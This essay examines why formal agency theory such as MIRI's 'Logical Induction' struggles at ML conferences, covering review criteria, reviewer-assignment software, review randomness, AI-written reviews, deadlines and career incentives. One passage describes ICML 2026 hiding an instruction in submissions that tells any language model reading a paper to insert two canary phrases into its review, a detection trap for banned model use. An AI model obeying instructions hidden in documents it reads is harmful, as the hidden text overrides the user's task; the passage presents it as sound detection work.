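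NeurIPS asks reviewers to weigh assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature, but this paper belongs to more than one literature. For logicians, any computable method is an achievement. An attractive 2013 proposal by Hutter and colleagues cannot be computed even approximately. Learning theorists usually expect a bound on the size of the errors after a given number of steps. They couldn't fairly ask for a calculable deadline covering every provable statement, because the paper proves that none exists. But deadlines for narrower classes of statements may be possible, and Garrabrant and colleagues suggest studying the trade-off between a logical inductor's runtime and how fast its prices settle. A reviewer could reasonably want one result of that kind.

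The remaining part of quality, evidence, causes no trouble under these rules, since a Theory paper needs no experiments.

To score well on clarity at NeurIPS, a paper needs intuition as well as rigour, and a clear statement of what is new. The stock market analogy supplies the intuition. The full paper is also unusually frank about its limits. It lists 17 properties that a good reasoner might have, claims 12 of them, says that the method lacks three, and leaves two open. The three missing properties are running efficiently, deciding what to think about, and becoming certain of a general law after seeing every instance of it. The last is unavoidable, because no computable method can have that property and also be logically consistent in the limit. A conference version would have to fit all this into nine pages, along with several unfamiliar definitions, so a low mark for clarity is possible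 but not inevitable.

Originality should be the easiest criterion for "Logical Induction" to meet. NeurIPS counts work as original if it defines a problem in a completely new way or combines tools from other disciplines in a new way. "Logical Induction" takes the Dutch book argument from the philosophy of probability and restricts the bookmaker to strategies that a computer can produce quickly. Ian Hacking proposed weakening the argument in 1967, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is similar in spirit, but he had no comparable theorem.

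Significance is the hardest to show. The authors could argue that they have made progress on an old problem, since the statistician I. J. Good recognised this gap in probability theory in 1950 and many people have tried to fill it. But NeurIPS refers to problems that the community has studied, and most of this work appeared in philosophy and logic. They could also present their criterion as a new abstraction. NeurIPS says that good abstractions give the community a vocabulary for studying emerging technologies and problems, so a reviewer might ask which technology this one helps people study.

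The best argument for the significance of logical induction would begin with the connections to machine learning that the full paper mentions only in its survey of related work. In 2012, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock used a betting market to design a learning algorithm, and logical induction can be seen as extending that idea to every statement in a formal language. The logical induction algorithm also resembles ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of many models and are popular in practice. A reviewer convinced by this might give a good mark for significance, but the rules would also allow a low mark from a reviewer who wasn't.

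These rules arrived ten years after *Logical Induction*, so they can't explain what happened to it. A reviewer who dislikes papers without experiments may still mark them down despite the guidelines. But if reviewers follow the rules, such a paper should not be rejected for lacking measurements. The risk is instead that reviewers will question its assumptions or that the audience won't be interested.

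### Is there a venue for reduced confusion?

Some researchers at MIRI thought the demand for data was only part of the mismatch. Nate Soares (2018), who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, complained in a footnote to a MIRI strategy update that AI had no venue for papers whose message is that researchers "used to be confused about X" and are now a little less confused. He thought the algorithm and theorems in *Logical Induction* mattered less than the change they reflected. A few years earlier, MIRI's researchers could not write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and now they could.

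The complaint is wrong about the formal rules in 2026, because a new definition that makes a subject easier to think about can count as a significant contribution. The complaint was probably too strong in 2018 as well. In 2016, NeurIPS accepted the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, whose reviewers liked the framework more than the theorems. In 2017, ICLR published "Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization", which argued that the usual explanations of why machine learning models work on new data could not account for neural networks. It suggested an alternative but didn't establish one. Its main achievement was to show people that they were confused, and NeurIPS now uses it as a model for Negative Results.

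Soares gave a better argument in the same footnote: once someone has cleared up a confusion, the answer usually sounds obvious, so it is hard to make it look impressive. NeurIPS's guidelines describe a hypothetical paper proving that a linear classifier, which separates two groups with a straight line, cannot reproduce a curved boundary. The result is correct, clear and important, but it fails on originality because readers already know it or wouldn't be surprised by it. A reviewer could easily make the same judgment about an insight that took years to reach and now seems like common sense.

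Authors can reduce this risk by showing that capable people had tried and failed to answer the question. Soares admits to having done this badly, explaining the original confusion poorly in every MIRI paper that Soares wrote for academic publication. *Logical Induction* does better because it describes decades of earlier proposals and where they fell short.

But explaining the confusion only helps if readers share it or can be brought to share it. Zhang and colleagues had an audience that trained neural networks every day and believed it knew roughly why they worked, while MIRI's researchers had no such audience. Soares says that sharing their results would have seemed more urgent if the rest of the world had been as worried by the same confusions, and that most people in the field "look at us kind of funny" when MIRI's researchers get excited about logical induction. So in 2018 they may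 have lacked readers troubled by the same questions more than they lacked a venue.

Soares wrote that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction or MIRI's decision theory and weren't supposed to, because both were meant to reduce confusion. A sceptical reviewer could have quoted that to support a low mark for significance. He and the reviewer would have disagreed less about the facts than about whether a theory with no immediate use deserves a place at the conference.

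### Established problems and new definitions

The conferences also accept plenty of pure theory, which they could not do if reviewers insisted on measurements. The two papers NeurIPS gives as examples of Theory are the one on the neural tangent kernel and "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry", by Bubeck and Sellke. Neural networks usually have far more parameters than they need to fit their data. Bubeck and Sellke's contribution is a theorem that fitting the data smoothly, so that small changes to an input have only small effects on the output, takes many more parameters than merely fitting it. Several of the agency papers in the main tracks also rest mainly on proofs.

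A preference for experiments can still matter in close cases. The cooperative game paper and Abel and colleagues' paper on rewards both included small experiments, which may have reassured reviewers who were unsure about the theory. But this preference can't be most of the explanation, because the conference can use a purely mathematical paper as its example of what to submit.

Another possibility is that reviewers welcome theorems about established problems but resist proposals for new definitions. Some of NeurIPS's advice suggests this. One of its examples is "Fairness Through Awareness", by Dwork and colleagues, which defines a fair system roughly as one that treats similar people similarly. NeurIPS says such a paper could be submitted under Theory, but recommends the separate track for evaluations and datasets because the main contribution is the definition of a new fairness metric. It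 assigns a paper on the foundations of causal inference to the track for position papers, partly because its main contribution is a conceptual stance and not "a concrete algorithmic pipeline". An agent foundations researcher might well conclude that the organisers would prefer to keep definitions out of the main track.

That would disadvantage *Logical Induction* in particular, because no finite record of a reasoner's prices can show whether it meets the logical induction criterion, whereas a fairness metric can at least be used to evaluate real systems. But NeurIPS is only suggesting where some well-known papers would fit, and these suggestions are hard to reconcile with its instruction that reviewers of Theory papers should value new definitions. NeurIPS's own example, the neural tangent kernel, is also a counterexample, since it was a new mathematical object when Jacot and colleagues defined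 it. The cooperative game was also new when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed it.

These two definitions were immediately useful to their reviewers. The kernel helped to explain how wide networks train, and other researchers could check the explanation on networks they already had. The cooperative game gave researchers already trying to infer rewards from behaviour a reason to expect people to teach as well as demonstrate. The definition of a logical inductor mostly leads to further theorems about logical inductors, and nobody can run one at a useful speed. This suggests that reviewers put up little resistance to a new definition that quickly helps them understand systems or problems they already study, but a good deal to one whose use lies in the future.

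Reviewers have a respectable reason to look for early usefulness in a new definition. Anyone can propose a definition, most never prove useful, and early usefulness is one of the few signs that one is worth learning. The drawback is that a definition meant for machines that don't exist yet will at first look much like one that will never be useful.

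## Are there reviewers able to judge it?

A reviewer has to know the problem a definition addresses to recognise that the definition is useful. Few machine learning researchers have worked on logical uncertainty or on MIRI's kind of decision theory, and one reviewer who assessed MIRI's research thought that only about 20 people could begin one of its projects. Even if all 20 had reviewed for NeurIPS in 2025, they would have been about one in a thousand of its reviewers, and the conference would still have had to send them the right papers.

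### How papers find reviewers

The big conferences use software for most of the matching between submissions and reviewers, and it usually starts by comparing text. OpenReview, the website NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR use for reviewing, compares each submission with a reviewer's past papers and gives an "affinity score" between 0 and 1. Its guide *How to Compute Affinity Scores Manually* recommends a pair of language models that specialise in scientific papers for this.

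Reviewers then bid on papers. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe how this worked at NeurIPS 2024, where reviewers could bid at five levels from "Very Low" to "Very High". The organisers turned each bid into a number and added it to the affinity score, which gave a match score $S_{p,r}$ for every paper $p$ and reviewer $r$. The standard method is to choose the assignment with the highest total score:

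$$\max_x \sum_{p,r} x_{p,r}\, S_{p,r}$$

Here $x_{p,r}$ is 1 if reviewer $r$ gets paper $p$ and 0 if not. Every paper must get enough reviewers, and no reviewer may get too many papers. In 2024 NeurIPS added some randomness to the assignment to make collusion harder, which lowered the total by about 2%.

Assigning reviewers to maximise the total score can be bad for an unusual paper. Suppose reviewers A and B can take one paper each. A scores 0.9 on a paper about language models and 0.4 on one about logical uncertainty, while B scores 0.4 and 0 on the same papers. The total is 0.9 if A takes the language model paper and B takes the logic paper, but 0.8 if they swap. The software therefore sends the logic paper to B, who knows nothing about it.

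NeurIPS seems to have avoided the worst mismatches between papers and reviewers. Xu, Fang and colleagues report that every match in 2024 had either a high affinity score or a positive bid, and that match scores did not differ between subject areas. But these scores come from the matching software itself, and comparing large areas would not reveal a problem with a handful of papers on agent foundations.

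AAAI, another large AI conference, combines the same inputs differently. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes raising the text score to a power that depends on the bid: 0.25 for "eager", 1 for no bid and 20 for "not willing". An eager reviewer with a text score of 0.1 gets 0.56, ahead of someone who scored 0.5 and didn't bid. A reviewer with a text score of zero stays at zero, even with an eager bid. Partway through the process, the organisers decided that text did not fully capture a paper's subject and gave subject areas 30% of the weight. Larger areas still got slightly better matches, possibly because they had more suitable reviewers to choose from.

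Many people review because they have to. Zhong (2026), in *Position: Want Better ML Reviews?*, complains that some conferences now require every eligible author to review, which usually means everyone with a few papers at recognised AI venues. Some of these authors contributed only a specialised component to their papers and are poor judges of anything else. According to Zhong, AAAI 2026 told reviewers to "do your best" even with papers outside their expertise.

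This duty also makes it hard for a new subject to find reviewers, because conferences recruit them from the people who already publish there. If agency theorists rarely publish at NeurIPS, NeurIPS will rarely ask them to review, and few of the people available to review the next paper on agency will know the subject.

### Why theory rooted in logic may match badly

A researcher who understands logical induction well might have written about it in a logic journal, a preprint and several forum posts. NeurIPS does not require reviewers to upload publications outside its topic areas, so the journal article may be missing from the researcher's profile, and the forum posts probably are too. OpenReview also lets organisers give preprints less weight and papers from chosen conferences more. The software could easily rate this researcher as a worse match for *Logical Induction* than someone who has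 never thought about the problem.

A reviewer's strong bid for a paper might correct the error. At NeurIPS 2024, some reviewers were assigned papers with which they had no measured affinity because they had bid "Very High" on them. But the conference has since put less weight on bids.

The text of the submission can mislead the software too. *MERIT* (2026) criticises existing methods because they measure the overall overlap between a paper and a reviewer's work without identifying which kinds of expertise the paper needs. *Logical Induction* is full of prices, traders and markets, so the software might choose an expert on auctions as its best match. That person could follow the analogy but might not know why a logician would care that the method is computable.

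There seems to be no published test of assignment software on agent foundations papers, so how well it matches them to reviewers is conjecture. The results for ordinary computer science are not encouraging. In *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023) collected 477 ratings from 58 researchers of their own expertise on papers they had read. They tested whether popular algorithms could pick which of two papers a researcher was better qualified to review, a task where guessing would be wrong half the time. The algorithms were wrong for 12–30% of the easy pairs, where the researcher's expertise differed greatly between the papers, and for 36–43% of the hard pairs, where it was high for both. Nearly all the papers were in computer science, so the error rate could be higher for a paper rooted in philosophy or logic.

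An area chair at NeurIPS can fix a bad match between paper and reviewer by formally inviting an outside reviewer, such as a logician, but has to notice the need and find someone willing while handling a dozen other papers. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), some of whom are ICML organisers, suggest an easier remedy: authors could state whether their paper is theoretical and what expertise it requires, and the conference could use their answers in matching.

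Some agency papers have had competent reviewers. Armstrong and Mindermann had one who knew the literature well enough to recognise a theorem from an earlier paper, but their subject was inverse reinforcement learning, which plenty of people at NeurIPS study. If there is a shortage of such reviewers, it should be worst for theory that starts from logic or philosophical decision theory.

### Scores in different research areas

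If research areas have different reviewers, the same score may mean different things in each. Xu, Dai and colleagues (July 2026) examined this in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, using 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2026. They used software to sort the papers into 219 topics by title and abstract. Their main comparisons allowed a paper to belong to several topics and covered the 146 topics with enough papers. Acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% for papers on recognition to 46.0% for those on radiance fields, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from images.

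That range could reflect better papers in some topics. To check this, Xu, Dai and colleagues predicted each paper's acceptance from its average score and year, then tested whether adding its topics improved the prediction. It did, but the evidence was not overwhelming. In their stricter test, chance alone would produce an improvement that large about 3% of the time.

Xu, Dai and colleagues also compared papers with nearly identical scores. Among papers averaging about 5 out of 10, 52.6% were accepted in the five most favoured topics and 6.6% in the five least favoured. They stress that this is the extreme. At the same score in 2026, the typical gap between two topics was 6.2 percentage points, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 15.3 points.

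Chance probably accounts for a lot of even these smaller gaps. If every topic had 80 papers at that score and a true acceptance rate of 30%, chance alone would produce a typical gap of about 5 points, and a gap of about 13 points between the 90th and 10th percentiles. This check is rough because the real topics differ in size, but it suggests that topic has only a modest effect on most papers.

The study has no category for theory, let alone for agency. The closest topics it reports are bandits, which concerns choosing between options with unknown rewards, and gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. Both attract many theoretical papers, and both did better than ICLR as a whole:

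| Topic | Accepted in 2025 | Accepted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 34.3% | 32.9% |
| Gradient descent | 36.4% | 34.9% |
| All of ICLR | 32.2% | 28.5% |

So ICLR does not seem hostile to mathematics. But these subjects have well-established audiences, and their success is weak evidence of how a theory unfamiliar to most reviewers would fare.

Xu, Dai and colleagues also tested whether the stricter topics had more expert reviewers. They found no sign that they did, but they measured expertise by how confident reviewers said they were, which is a poor guide here. At NeurIPS 2024, reviewers were less confident in theoretical areas such as learning theory and causal inference, and Xu, Fang and colleagues suspected that the papers were simply harder to review.

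There is some evidence that matching reviewers to papers better helps unusual work. Xu, Dai and colleagues cite the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which matched reviewers to types of contribution. Unusual types had previously been at a disadvantage, but that year they did slightly better than the rest.

### How much depends on who reviews a paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how often a second set of reviewers would reach a different decision. In 2014 it gave 166 papers to two independent committees, which disagreed about 43 of them (25.9%). Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, later estimated that half the variation in the scores was subjective. In 2021 NeurIPS repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed about 203 (23.0%), as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine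 Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

In 2021 the two committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and most of their agreement was about papers to reject. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but only 99 papers were on both lists. About half of the accepted papers would therefore have changed if NeurIPS had run the process again. If the committees had accepted the same numbers at random, they would have disagreed about 35% of the papers, so reviewers did considerably better than chance.

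The most recent measurement is an estimate based on public ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used these scores to separate differences between papers from differences between reviewers, then simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend over the nine years. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because when Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it gave 21.9%, compared with the experiment's 26.6%, counted the same way.

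Individual reviewers agree even less than committees do. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) finds that, across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, independent reviewers agree 61% of the time about which of two papers is better. Part of the disagreement arises because the two papers usually have different reviewers, and some reviewers are stricter than others.

This randomness makes a single rejection weak evidence about a paper, but it can't explain why a whole subject is missing. If a good paper has an even chance each time and the decisions are independent, it has an 87.5% chance of getting in within three submissions. Luck evens out over many papers and attempts, but a systematic mismatch between papers and reviewers persists because each new committee is likely to lack the same expertise as the last.

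### Do reviewers penalise unfamiliar work?

The best evidence that reviewers mark down novel work comes from medicine. *Looking across and looking beyond the knowledge frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) studied a research grant competition at a leading university, in which the researchers randomly assigned evaluators to proposals. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. An earlier version of the work, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), estimated that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. That would move an average proposal from the 50th percentile to about the 45th, which could lead to the rejection of a borderline proposal but not a strong one.

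Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. If the same is true at conferences, a reviewer from another field may be more generous to a paper on agency than a specialist. But even the evaluators whose expertise was far from a proposal's topic were judging medical research and knew what a good medical project looks like, whereas a reviewer of *Logical Induction* may have no such standard.

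Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, found more encouraging results in submissions to 49 scientific journals. They measured novelty by how unusual a combination of journals each manuscript cited. More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, and reviewers did not disagree more about them. Wadley explains in *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* that the journals favoured novel research that was well situated in the existing literature.

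Neither result applies directly to conference reviewing. Grant reviewers have to guess whether a project will work, whereas a conference reviewer has the finished theorem. But Boudreau and colleagues could attribute only a minority of the novelty penalty to doubts about feasibility, so this difference matters less than it may seem. Journal editors usually choose reviewers individually, which should match reviewers to papers better than conference software does. The journal study is also observational, so authors may have sent these journals only their most convincing novel work.

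Both studies also deal with novelty inside established sciences, whereas a paper on agent foundations can be conventional within its own small literature and still be unfamiliar to all its reviewers. The journal study probably better predicts how such a paper will fare, since the agency papers that NeurIPS and ICML have accepted were mostly well situated in the same way.

### Reviews written by AI

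Some reviewers now have a language model write their reviews. Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, or about 16,000, were entirely AI-written. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. The organisers also ran two detectors and alerted the area chair when both classed a review as entirely AI-written. They did not penalise reviewers on that evidence alone, because detectors make mistakes.

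ICML 2026 had two review policies. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. To enforce the ban, the organisers hid an instruction in each submission telling any language model that read it to include in its review two phrases picked at random from a list of 170,000. Agarwal and colleagues report that this exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. The trick catches only people who give the file to a model and paste in its output, and the organisers acted only against reviewers who had agreed to the ban. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 21% for ICLR.

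AI assistance could help reviewers judge formal agency theory. A language model can explain Löb's theorem to a reviewer who has never heard of it and point out earlier work in philosophy. In 2026 NeurIPS set up a trial to learn whether such help improves reviews. According to NeurIPS's *AI Reviewing Experiment*, some reviewers would work alone, some would use a language model however they liked, and some would use one with more structured guidance. Area chairs would then assess the reviews without knowing which group each came from.

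Replacing human reviewers with language models is riskier. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models can agree with one another much more than human committees do, particularly when the models come from the same family. But they can agree and still be wrong, because similar models may share a blind spot. If they all undervalue work that looks unlike ordinary machine learning, an author would get the same wrong judgment every time. Human reviewers disagree more, so a paper resubmitted the next year might reach reviewers who judge it better.

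### Checking a proof and judging a definition

Checking proofs is one part of the job that computers already do much better than tired reviewers. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the ones before. Writing such a proof used to take experts a great deal of work. AI systems can now do much of it, so checking a proof this way is becoming easier.

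NeurIPS accepts code as supplementary material, so authors could submit a formal proof with their paper. This would remove a weakness in conference reviewing, since NeurIPS reviewers can skip the proofs in an appendix. A formal version could also have settled one reviewer's doubts about a proof in the cooperative game paper.

Someone still has to check that the formal definitions match the paper's description of them. Suppose an author formalises *Logical Induction* but mistakenly defines "exploit" so that no trader can satisfy the definition. Every sequence of prices then meets the criterion, including one that keeps "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever. The main theorem becomes trivial, and the proof-checking program still accepts the proof.

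A definition can also contain no technical mistakes and still be the wrong one. Under the definition of a logical inductor, only unlimited gains count as exploitation, so a reasoner could lose a billion dollars to one trader and still qualify, provided the losses eventually stop. A reviewer has to decide whether that is a reasonable idealisation or a sign that the definition misses something important about good reasoning, and checking the proof won't settle this.

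*General agents need world models* raises a similar question, because the agents in its theorem don't have to consult the model they have learned. A reviewer who thinks an agent has a world model only if it consults one when it acts could accept the proof and still disagree with the title's claim.

Reviewers can assess a definition by trying it on clear cases, looking for absurd ones that it lets in, and checking whether it has welcome consequences that nobody built into it. Logical induction does well on the last test, since ten of its twelve listed properties are consequences of this kind. A good theorist from another area could appreciate that. But judging whether those were the right twelve properties takes familiarity with decades of work on logical uncertainty, which few NeurIPS reviewers have.

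## Do annual deadlines and doctoral careers steer researchers to other problems?

Conference deadlines and the academic job market may discourage people from writing formal agency theory, since a doctoral student who needs publications soon takes a risk by spending years looking for a better definition of agency. If so, conferences would publish little of it even if reviewers were fair and well informed.

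### The conference calendar

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each take submissions once a year. The dates that NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML have announced for the current cycle fit together closely:

| Conference | Papers due | Decisions | Wait until the next deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 1 day (ICLR) |
| ICLR 2027 | 25 September 2026 | 16 December 2026 | 37 days (ICML) |
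| ICML 2027 | 22 January 2027 | 3 May 2027 | 3 days, if NeurIPS keeps its May date |

Researchers whose paper keeps being rejected could therefore get three decisions on it in just under a year. They would need to plan ahead, because ICLR required abstracts six days before NeurIPS announced its decisions.

This schedule doesn't force anyone to work quickly. A researcher can spend three years on a definition and submit it at whichever deadline comes next. Anyone who misses a deadline waits less than five months for another.

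The timetable also makes it hard to revise a theory after the reviews arrive. NeurIPS gave authors one week for discussion in 2026, and ICML gave them six days, according to AI Scholar's *ICML 2026*, a listing of conference dates. ICLR allows two weeks and accepts revised papers, but warns that reviewers may ignore significant changes. Empirical researchers can often run a missing experiment in that time. But suppose a reviewer of *Logical Induction* objects that large but finite losses ought to count as exploitation. If the authors agree, they need a new definition and new proofs of every result that followed from the old one. They can't do that in a week, so they must either defend the old definition or start again with new reviewers.

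Page limits add to the difficulty because unfamiliar definitions require more explanation than familiar ones. ICML allowed eight pages of main text in 2026, one fewer than NeurIPS.

### The pressure to publish quickly

Deadlines can still influence which problems people choose. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who was then on the ICLR board and the NeurIPS advisory board, argued this in early 2020 in *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*. His group faced a deadline roughly every two months, counting the conferences on computer vision and language, and students sometimes asked him two months before one for an idea they could finish in time. He gathered that students were graduating with at least 50% more papers than 20 or 30 years earlier, and thought that the papers had lost depth and quality. He was convinced that some of the most important advances had come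 from people with time to think deeply and check things carefully. He proposed that researchers submit to a fast journal first and that conferences choose from the papers it had accepted.

A student looking for an idea to fit a deadline is unlikely to pick logical uncertainty. But Bengio was describing his own experience, and those students might have had no interest in logic even without a deadline.

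Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Position: The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* that university AI faculty now publish more than 4.5 papers a year each, double the rate of a decade earlier. That is also over twice the rate in other parts of computer science, including theory, where output per person stayed fairly stable. They count someone who works in both AI and theory as half a person in each. The figures cover professors, who put their names on many students' papers, so they don't measure how much a single student produces.

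Chen, Duan and colleagues also warn that results go out of date while authors wait for a conference, and that a rejected paper may no longer look new at the next one. This should affect formal agency theory less than most machine learning. *Logical Induction* addresses a problem that had been open for decades, so a solution that was new in May would almost certainly still be new in September.

In its 2027 call for papers, ICLR tells experienced authors that "what we want most is your slow science". *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* also explains a new limit of 20 papers per author. Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than that the year before, so the limit will make no difference to a student deciding between several short projects and one long one.

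Another new limit at ICLR could affect people who come to agency from logic or philosophy. If none of a paper's authors has published at a major AI venue, each may submit only one such paper. ICLR's list of venues includes UAI and omits *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* and the conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge. But theorists who work slowly rarely have two papers ready at once, so the limit probably keeps out very little of their work.

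### What employers reward

Students also have to think about what employers want. ICLR's organisers say that one purpose of peer review is to help institutions allocate jobs, tenure and grant money. In *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a 2026 post on the blog argmin, Berkeley machine learning professor Ben Recht describes ICML as approving a random 20–25% of submissions as "papers acceptable to go on one's CV". A young researcher from India replied that people there still treat NeurIPS and ICML as the highest bar, and felt "broken" by the suggestion that acceptance was a lottery.

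This evidence doesn't show how many papers a student needs. It would be better to compare the publication records of people who got jobs with those of similar people who didn't, or to survey hiring committees and laboratories about what they expect. The faculty figures are a poor substitute, but they suggest that expectations vary by field, because theorists in computer science departments publish less than half as much as their colleagues in AI. A student of agency who applied for jobs as a theorist might need fewer papers, if the hiring committee recognised the work as theory.

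### Eight short projects or two long ones

A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a student has four years for research, enough for eight projects of six months or two projects of two years. Each project yields one paper, and the student submits each paper up to three times. Each submission has a 25% chance of acceptance, which is close to the real rate at these conferences. If the decisions are independent, a paper gets in with probability

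$$1-(1-0.25)^3 \approx 0.58$$

On average, the eight short projects yield about 4.6 accepted papers and the two long ones about 1.2. The student with long projects has an 18% chance of finishing with no accepted paper, compared with 0.1% for the student with short ones.

Long projects might have better odds, because the student has had time to do something substantial. They might also have worse odds, if few reviewers know the subject. The last column shows how many short papers an employer would have to consider each long paper worth for the two plans to come out equal:

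| Chance per submission for a long project | Expected papers from two long projects | Chance of no paper | Required value of a long paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 53% | 8.5 short papers |
| 25% | 1.2 | 18% | 4.0 short papers |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2% | 2.6 short papers |
| 100% | 2.0 | 0% | 2.3 short papers |

A better chance of acceptance removes most of the risk of finishing with no accepted papers, but the student would still have fewer papers. Even if the conferences were certain to accept both long papers, the student would need an employer who valued each of them more than two short ones.

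The calculation overstates how well long projects do because it ignores when decisions arrive. Three submission attempts take about a year. If the student applies for jobs at the end of the fourth year, the first long project has produced 0.6 papers on average, and the second has only just finished. By then the short projects have produced about 3.7 papers, assuming three attempts for each of the first six and one for the seventh.

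It is also too harsh, because long projects often produce smaller results along the way. Garrabrant and others at MIRI completed two shorter papers on logical uncertainty before they wrote up *Logical Induction*. If each long project also produced two such papers, and all three papers had the usual 25% odds, the four-year total would rise from 1.2 to about 3.5. But a student whose first two years produce only definitions that don't work would have no such papers to submit.

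AI tools may widen the gap. ICLR's call for papers suggests that experienced authors can now finish the kind of project they used to do in perhaps half the time. At that rate, the student could complete sixteen short projects and expect about nine papers. AI systems can also prove theorems quickly, which shortens the long projects too. But ICLR's organisers think current systems have poor taste in research questions, and choosing a definition depends heavily on taste.

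### Risk and reward in biomedicine

Employers may care about a paper's influence as well as the number of papers. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013, published in a sociology journal in 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans examined whether bold research is more influential. They took about 6.5 million abstracts of biomedical papers and recorded which chemicals appeared together. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the relationships in the literature repeated known ones, 12.4% were new relationships between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a chemical that nobody had studied before.

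Bolder papers received more citations on average. The figures were 8.38 for papers that only repeated known relationships, 11.00 for papers with a new relationship, and 12.90 for papers with a new chemical. But these averages leave out projects that failed and never led to a paper. Write $p$ for a project's chance of success. A scientist who cares only about expected citations will find a new chemical and a repeat equally attractive when

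$$12.90\,p_{\text{new chemical}} = 8.38\,p_{\text{repeat}}$$

So scientists who work on a new chemical can expect at least as many citations as from a repeat only if their chance of success is at least 65% as high. For a new relationship, the figure is 76%. Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that bold projects succeed so often, and concluded that citations don't make up for the risk. Their data contained no failed projects, so this conclusion relied on their judgment.

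Their calculation also leaves out time. If a project with a new chemical takes twice as long, its citations per year of work halve, and it then needs 1.3 times the repeat project's chance of success. For a scientist whose repeat projects succeed more than 77% of the time, that would require a chance above 100%.

Prizes may make up for some of this. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had published bold work more often than typical scientists, and Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists take risks in the hope of such recognition. But a prize that might come years later doesn't help someone find a first job. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), an article about the research, notes that young researchers will favour incremental experiments when they are under pressure to publish often.

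Biomedical chemists who study a new compound take a risk, but their colleagues already agree on how to test it. A theorist who proposes a new definition of agency also has to persuade people that they need one. The penalty for boldness is therefore probably larger in agency theory, though nobody seems to have measured it.

### Advice and reputation

Students who want to work on AI safety also follow advice when choosing their subjects. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten research areas for students and researchers who want to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. He gave agent foundations 3 out of 10 for helpfulness to that goal, 8 for educational value and 8 for neglect.

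Critch gave the 3 despite believing that targeted work could be extremely helpful, because he thought a better understanding of agents could also help people build harmful systems or manipulate public opinion. Educational value is how much researchers improve their own thinking about these risks by studying a subject or contributing to it. Agent foundations scored higher on this than any other area. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thought necessary. He estimated that about half the world's progress in agent foundations happened at MIRI, and wrote that academic work on it "hasn't grown much".

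Critch's explicit career advice favored interpretability, the study of how to make AI systems' reasoning understandable to people. Critch gave it 8 for helpfulness and called it a "pretty robustly safe and valuable career move" for new AI researchers. A student who followed the scores might well learn some agent foundations and write a thesis on interpretability. One commenter, Adam Shimi, was "more into agent foundations kind of stuff" but had just suggested interpretability to a friend who asked what to study in a PhD to reduce these risks. Students who avoid the theory because they share Critch's worry about misuse are judging the research itself, rather than choosing interpretability because it is safer for their careers.

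MIRI's reputation may also have discouraged researchers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. The foundation believed MIRI had often communicated in a way that harmed the subject, and that some mainstream AI researchers had become reluctant to work on the risks of advanced AI "for fear of being associated with MIRI and its ideas".

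This is weak evidence, because Open Philanthropy named no such researchers and gave no numbers. The fear it described applied to all technical work on AI risk, though it was probably strongest for agent foundations, the subject most closely linked to MIRI. Conference reviewers don't see authors' names, so students would have worried mostly about supervisors and hiring committees. The fear is probably weaker now that the largest AI companies regularly publish alignment research.

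### Students who choose other slow subjects

Time is probably not the main obstacle, because doctoral students write theses in logic, pure mathematics and learning theory, where one result can take years. ICLR also accepts papers on bandits at an above-average rate.

The difference may be that these subjects have established problems. A student of bandits starts with a standard model, a list of known bounds, and some idea of which ones people want to improve. A better bound in a special case is enough for a paper, so the student can work on a hard problem for years and publish parts of the answer along the way. In agent foundations, a student may first have to work out what the problem is. A definition that almost works may be useless, and it is hard to tell after six months whether the project is going well.

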